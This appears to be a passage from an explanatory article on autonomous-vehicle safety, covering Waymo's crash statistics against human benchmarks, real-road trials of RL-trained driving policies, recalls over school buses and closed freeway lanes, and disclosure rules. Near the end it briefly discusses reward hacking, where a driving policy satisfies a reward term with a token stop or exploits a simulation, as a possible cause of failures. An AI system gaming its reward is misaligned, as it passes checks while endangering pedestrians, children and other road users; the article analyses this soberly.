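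A large difference from human drivers can be detected over far fewer miles. An example on Waymo's safety data page uses 34 crashes with airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than human drivers would have had. That difference would be statistically significant even if the human figures covered only 10 million miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, more human data barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes.

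### What a software update does to the count

Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But robotaxi software changes every few weeks or months. If each release is treated as a new driver, its mileage starts from zero.

Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so it covered roughly 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the company's releases of 20 August and 5 November. Even with no deaths, that distance could only show that the death rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate.

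Starting from zero with each new release is too strict, since a new release usually drives much like the old one. Waymo pools data from all its releases and notes that safety researchers often do the same for automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. But pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose one release had tripled the rate of injury crashes for 22 million of Waymo's 271 million miles. The overall reduction compared with human drivers would have been 79% instead of 82%, and the total alone would not have revealed the problem. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, using tests before deployment.

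### Waymo's record on city streets

No human driver was in the car for any of the 271.3 million miles. About a third of the miles are from Phoenix, 30% from the San Francisco Bay Area and a quarter from Los Angeles, with the rest from Austin and Atlanta. The expected numbers in this table are the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, calculated from Waymo's published differences.

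| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals treat the human benchmark rate as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not errors in the benchmark.

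The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters because injury crashes are far more common in some places than others. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, where Waymo's rate is 90% lower, and 2.49 in Los Angeles, where it is 65% lower.

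The reduction also depends strongly on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car behind. There were 9 head-on airbag crashes instead of 13, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

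An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer data cover more than four times the mileage and also show reductions.

### Objections to the comparison

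Waymo analyses its own record, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* argues that unreported human crashes make robotaxis even safer than the figures suggest. For injury crashes, this applies the correction twice, because Waymo's figure already includes unreported crashes. The argument may be right for airbag crashes, where Waymo makes no correction.

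The benchmark also includes old cars, which lack newer safety features. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the other cars explains little of the difference.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it is based on three crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles.

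Other gaps concern where and when the cars drive. Quartz mentions criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The five cities get little snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too little on them.

The most important gap for negative side effects is that Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. The comparison would therefore leave out a crash in which a robotaxi cut in and made two other cars collide. The rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, because police data also leave out a human driver's car that causes a crash without being touched. But neither rate includes this kind of harm, or hard braking that ends without a collision.

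### Why the record can't be credited to RL

These figures are good evidence that Waymo's whole system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it covers. They don't show which part of the system is responsible. The cars have cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer that checks each planned path. Staff can also remotely give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation. In its August 2026 post, Waymo says that closed-loop simulation is essential for making techniques such as RL usable, but it doesn't say how much of the driving policy's training uses such techniques.

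Some of the advantage would exist with any training method, because a computer is never drunk and Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes and distraction in 10%.

To isolate the effect of RL, a company could build two versions of its software that differ only in the RL stage and assign them to cars at random. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If RL had halved the rate, each version would need about 37 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If RL had cut it by a fifth, each would need about 420 million. No company has published such a comparison. The test would also put some passengers in cars running the version that the company expects to be worse.

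Other developers describe their use of RL in even less detail. Tesla, NVIDIA, Momenta and XPeng all report using it, but none of their accounts includes crash rates with and without RL. Wayve, the British company that Kendall co-founded, ran the 2018 Twizy experiment, but that experiment is not evidence of how Wayve trains its current products.

### Trials of policies known to use RL

A few research teams have put an RL-trained policy on a real vehicle and explained how they trained it. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) and Xiaomi's *DriveZero* report two of the most recent trials.

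| Trial | Vehicle | Speed and distance | Supervision | What the team measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Renault Twizy | Up to 10 km/h on 250 m of private road | Safety driver | Distance between takeovers | Random driving; driving straight |
| Interstate 24, 2022 | 100 cars | Rush-hour highway traffic | A driver in every car | Traffic waves and fuel use | Nearby traffic, without random assignment |
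| H-DSAC, 2025 | Unmanned ground vehicle | Two campus routes | Human supervisor | Takeovers and completed routes | In simulation only |
| ICDP, 2026 | Full-scale truck | Snow-covered test track | Closed track | Qualitative results | None |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Ford E-Transit van | Up to 15 km/h, 60 short trials per policy | Safety driver and safety layer | Takeovers and completed tasks | A policy trained with another reward |
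| *DriveZero*, 2026 | "Small fleet" | Urban traffic, no mileage given | Not stated | No figures published | None |

The largest test took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, sent 100 cars into morning traffic. RL-trained controllers adjusted the cars' adaptive cruise control to smooth out stop-and-go waves, while human drivers steered. The researchers tracked the surrounding traffic with roadside cameras and reported a trend towards lower fuel use close behind the controlled cars.

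The test showed that policies trained in simulation can run on many cars in real traffic at once. It is weak evidence about safety because it measured smoothness and fuel use, and a person was ready to take over in every car. The controllers could only change cruise-control settings, so they had little opportunity for an exploit like blocking the ramp in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

### Two rewards on the same van

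Huang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of a reward on a real road. They trained two policies in CARLA and put both on the same electric van in Madison, Wisconsin, with the same camera and control software and no further training.

The first policy, VLM-RL, learned from a reward that, like DriveMind's, compares single camera images with descriptions of good and bad driving. The second, DriveVLM-RL, learned from the same reward with one addition. When a detector found a hazard during training, a larger model used several images to select a description, such as a pedestrian crossing the road ahead, and the reward fell if the car kept going. Neither reward controlled the van, so a difference on the road should reflect what the policies had learned.

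| 20 trials of each task | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Followed another vehicle successfully | 14 | 18 |
| Got past an obstacle successfully | 5 | 16 |
| Handled a stop sign successfully | 2 | 15 |
| Safety driver intervened at the stop sign | 16 | 4 |

If the two policies had been equally likely to need help at the stop sign, a gap as large as 16 to 4 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The difference in following another vehicle is small enough to be due to chance.

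It is less certain that the reward caused the difference. RL results vary with the random numbers used in training, so two policies trained with the same reward can also drive differently. Repeated trials with one trained network can't measure that variation. In simulated tests of the full system, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on 8 of 30 routes and VLM-RL on 6, a much smaller gap than on the road. The extra part of the reward might matter most in the hazards staged in the road trials, but checking this would require training each policy several times. A safety driver who knew which policy was driving could also have intervened sooner for one than for the other.

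The van's safety layer may have caused some of the successful stops. It limited the van's speed to 15 km/h and braked fully if an obstacle came within a set distance. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images from the stop-sign scene without moving the van, DriveVLM-RL lowered its target speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h on frames with a detected hazard. They caution that replaying single frames only approximates real driving. Both policies had the same safety layer, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the 15 successes hard to interpret.

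All the trials took place on one day, on straight or gently curved roads. The original policy and the version adapted for the van each succeeded on at most 10% of routes in simulated towns they hadn't trained in. Huang and colleagues call the road trials a proof of concept.

### DriveZero's small fleet

Xiaomi's road trial involved more demanding traffic, but the company published no measurements, such as distance driven or number of takeovers, and no comparison with another policy. The cars ran the DriveRL policy, which is the RL-trained teacher in *DriveZero*, not the camera-only student that learned from it. Separate software on each car detects other road users, maps the lanes and passes this information to the policy. Xiaomi released a video of the system driving on a crowded city street.

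Xiaomi used self-play for these cars, though it had left it out of its main benchmark version. Self-play helped little on nuPlan, which Xiaomi attributes to the benchmark's rule-based traffic. Xiaomi chose it for the road because other drivers react to the car in ways that rule-based and replayed traffic don't. This may well have been the right decision, but Xiaomi couldn't confirm it on the benchmark and didn't test it in the road trial.

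Xiaomi has published the form of DriveRL's reward, which few companies do. At each step the policy can receive a small reward for driving quality, which is the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. If any score is zero, the policy receives no quality reward for that step. Serious events such as collisions carry a separate penalty and end the drive. An outsider could apply Knox and colleagues' checks to this reward if given the weights and a few sample drives.

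### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating a Waymo that, with no safety driver on board, had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving so many miles, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

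The school bus violations had also been happening in Austin. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 cases there, and asked whether the company would stop operating at the times requested. Waymo had already updated the software when it issued a recall in December. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was stopped or stopping for a bus could set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

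Further incidents occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of NHTSA, is examining them and has not yet determined the probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

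According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been on the road for 89 days before that date, while almost a year passed between the update and the new review. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and 60% of the incidents came after the update, for example, the number per day fell by more than half. The public filing doesn't give the total, so an outsider can't calculate the real change. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

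### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, reported two recalls that each appeared to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. In a separate case, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

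California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not count towards its crash rate, even if that rate included freeway driving.

The second recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. In its August post, Waymo had given an officer directing traffic by hand as its example of a scene that vision-language models help the car interpret. The recall doesn't show whether those models failed, because a car can recognise a signal and still take the wrong action.

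### Whether the record can reveal a reward flaw

Waymo's description of the school-bus fault rules out one simple explanation. A car that has stopped for a bus, or is about to, has probably detected it. Several other explanations remain:

- **Perception.** The car loses sight of the lights or the stop arm while it waits.
- **Conflicting rules.** The recall report also mentions features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles. If one of these triggers wrongly, it might tell the car to move.
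- **A missing rule.** The training reward might penalise driving past a bus without stopping, but have no term for leaving too soon.
- **Reward hacking.** The reward might have a term for waiting that the policy has learned to satisfy with a brief stop, much as the Tartu policy avoided the red line by using the other lane.

All four causes could produce the same video. The Tartu researchers could distinguish such causes because they had the training code and could test the policy. Someone investigating the bus incidents would need to know what the car detected at each moment, which component made it move, and how the training reward scored waiting and leaving. If Waymo didn't train this behaviour with RL, there may be no reward to examine.

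A remedy can work without showing what caused the failure. Keeping cars off freeways, for example, prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes whether the fault is in the maps, the detectors or a reward for making progress. A software update could reveal more about the cause, but only if the company explained what it had changed.

The same difficulty applies to crashes. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle struck and injured a child near an elementary school. Comparing the car with a reference driver such as ReD could help establish whether a careful person would have avoided the collision, but not whether the car had detected the child too late or had learned to drive too fast near schools.

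### What companies have to disclose

Under an NHTSA order, operators of driverless cars must report crashes that cause, or allegedly cause, injury or property damage. The reports include details such as how badly people were hurt and whether airbags deployed, but not how the company trained the software or what reward it used. Operators don't have to report a robotaxi that passes a school bus without crashing, and NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo robotaxis passing school buses after media reports. During an investigation, the agency can demand technical information, and it planned to examine how Waymo's system is designed to obey school-bus laws. Companies can ask the agency to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential.

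European and UN rules rely more on approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to document the system's design and safety concept for the approval authority. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are similar, and neither set of rules requires manufacturers to publish their reward functions.

The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training methods and what the system is "designed to optimise for", which for an RL policy would presumably include the reward. However, the Act exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law from most of its requirements, including this one. For those vehicles, it only requires the European Commission to take the requirements into account when writing future rules.
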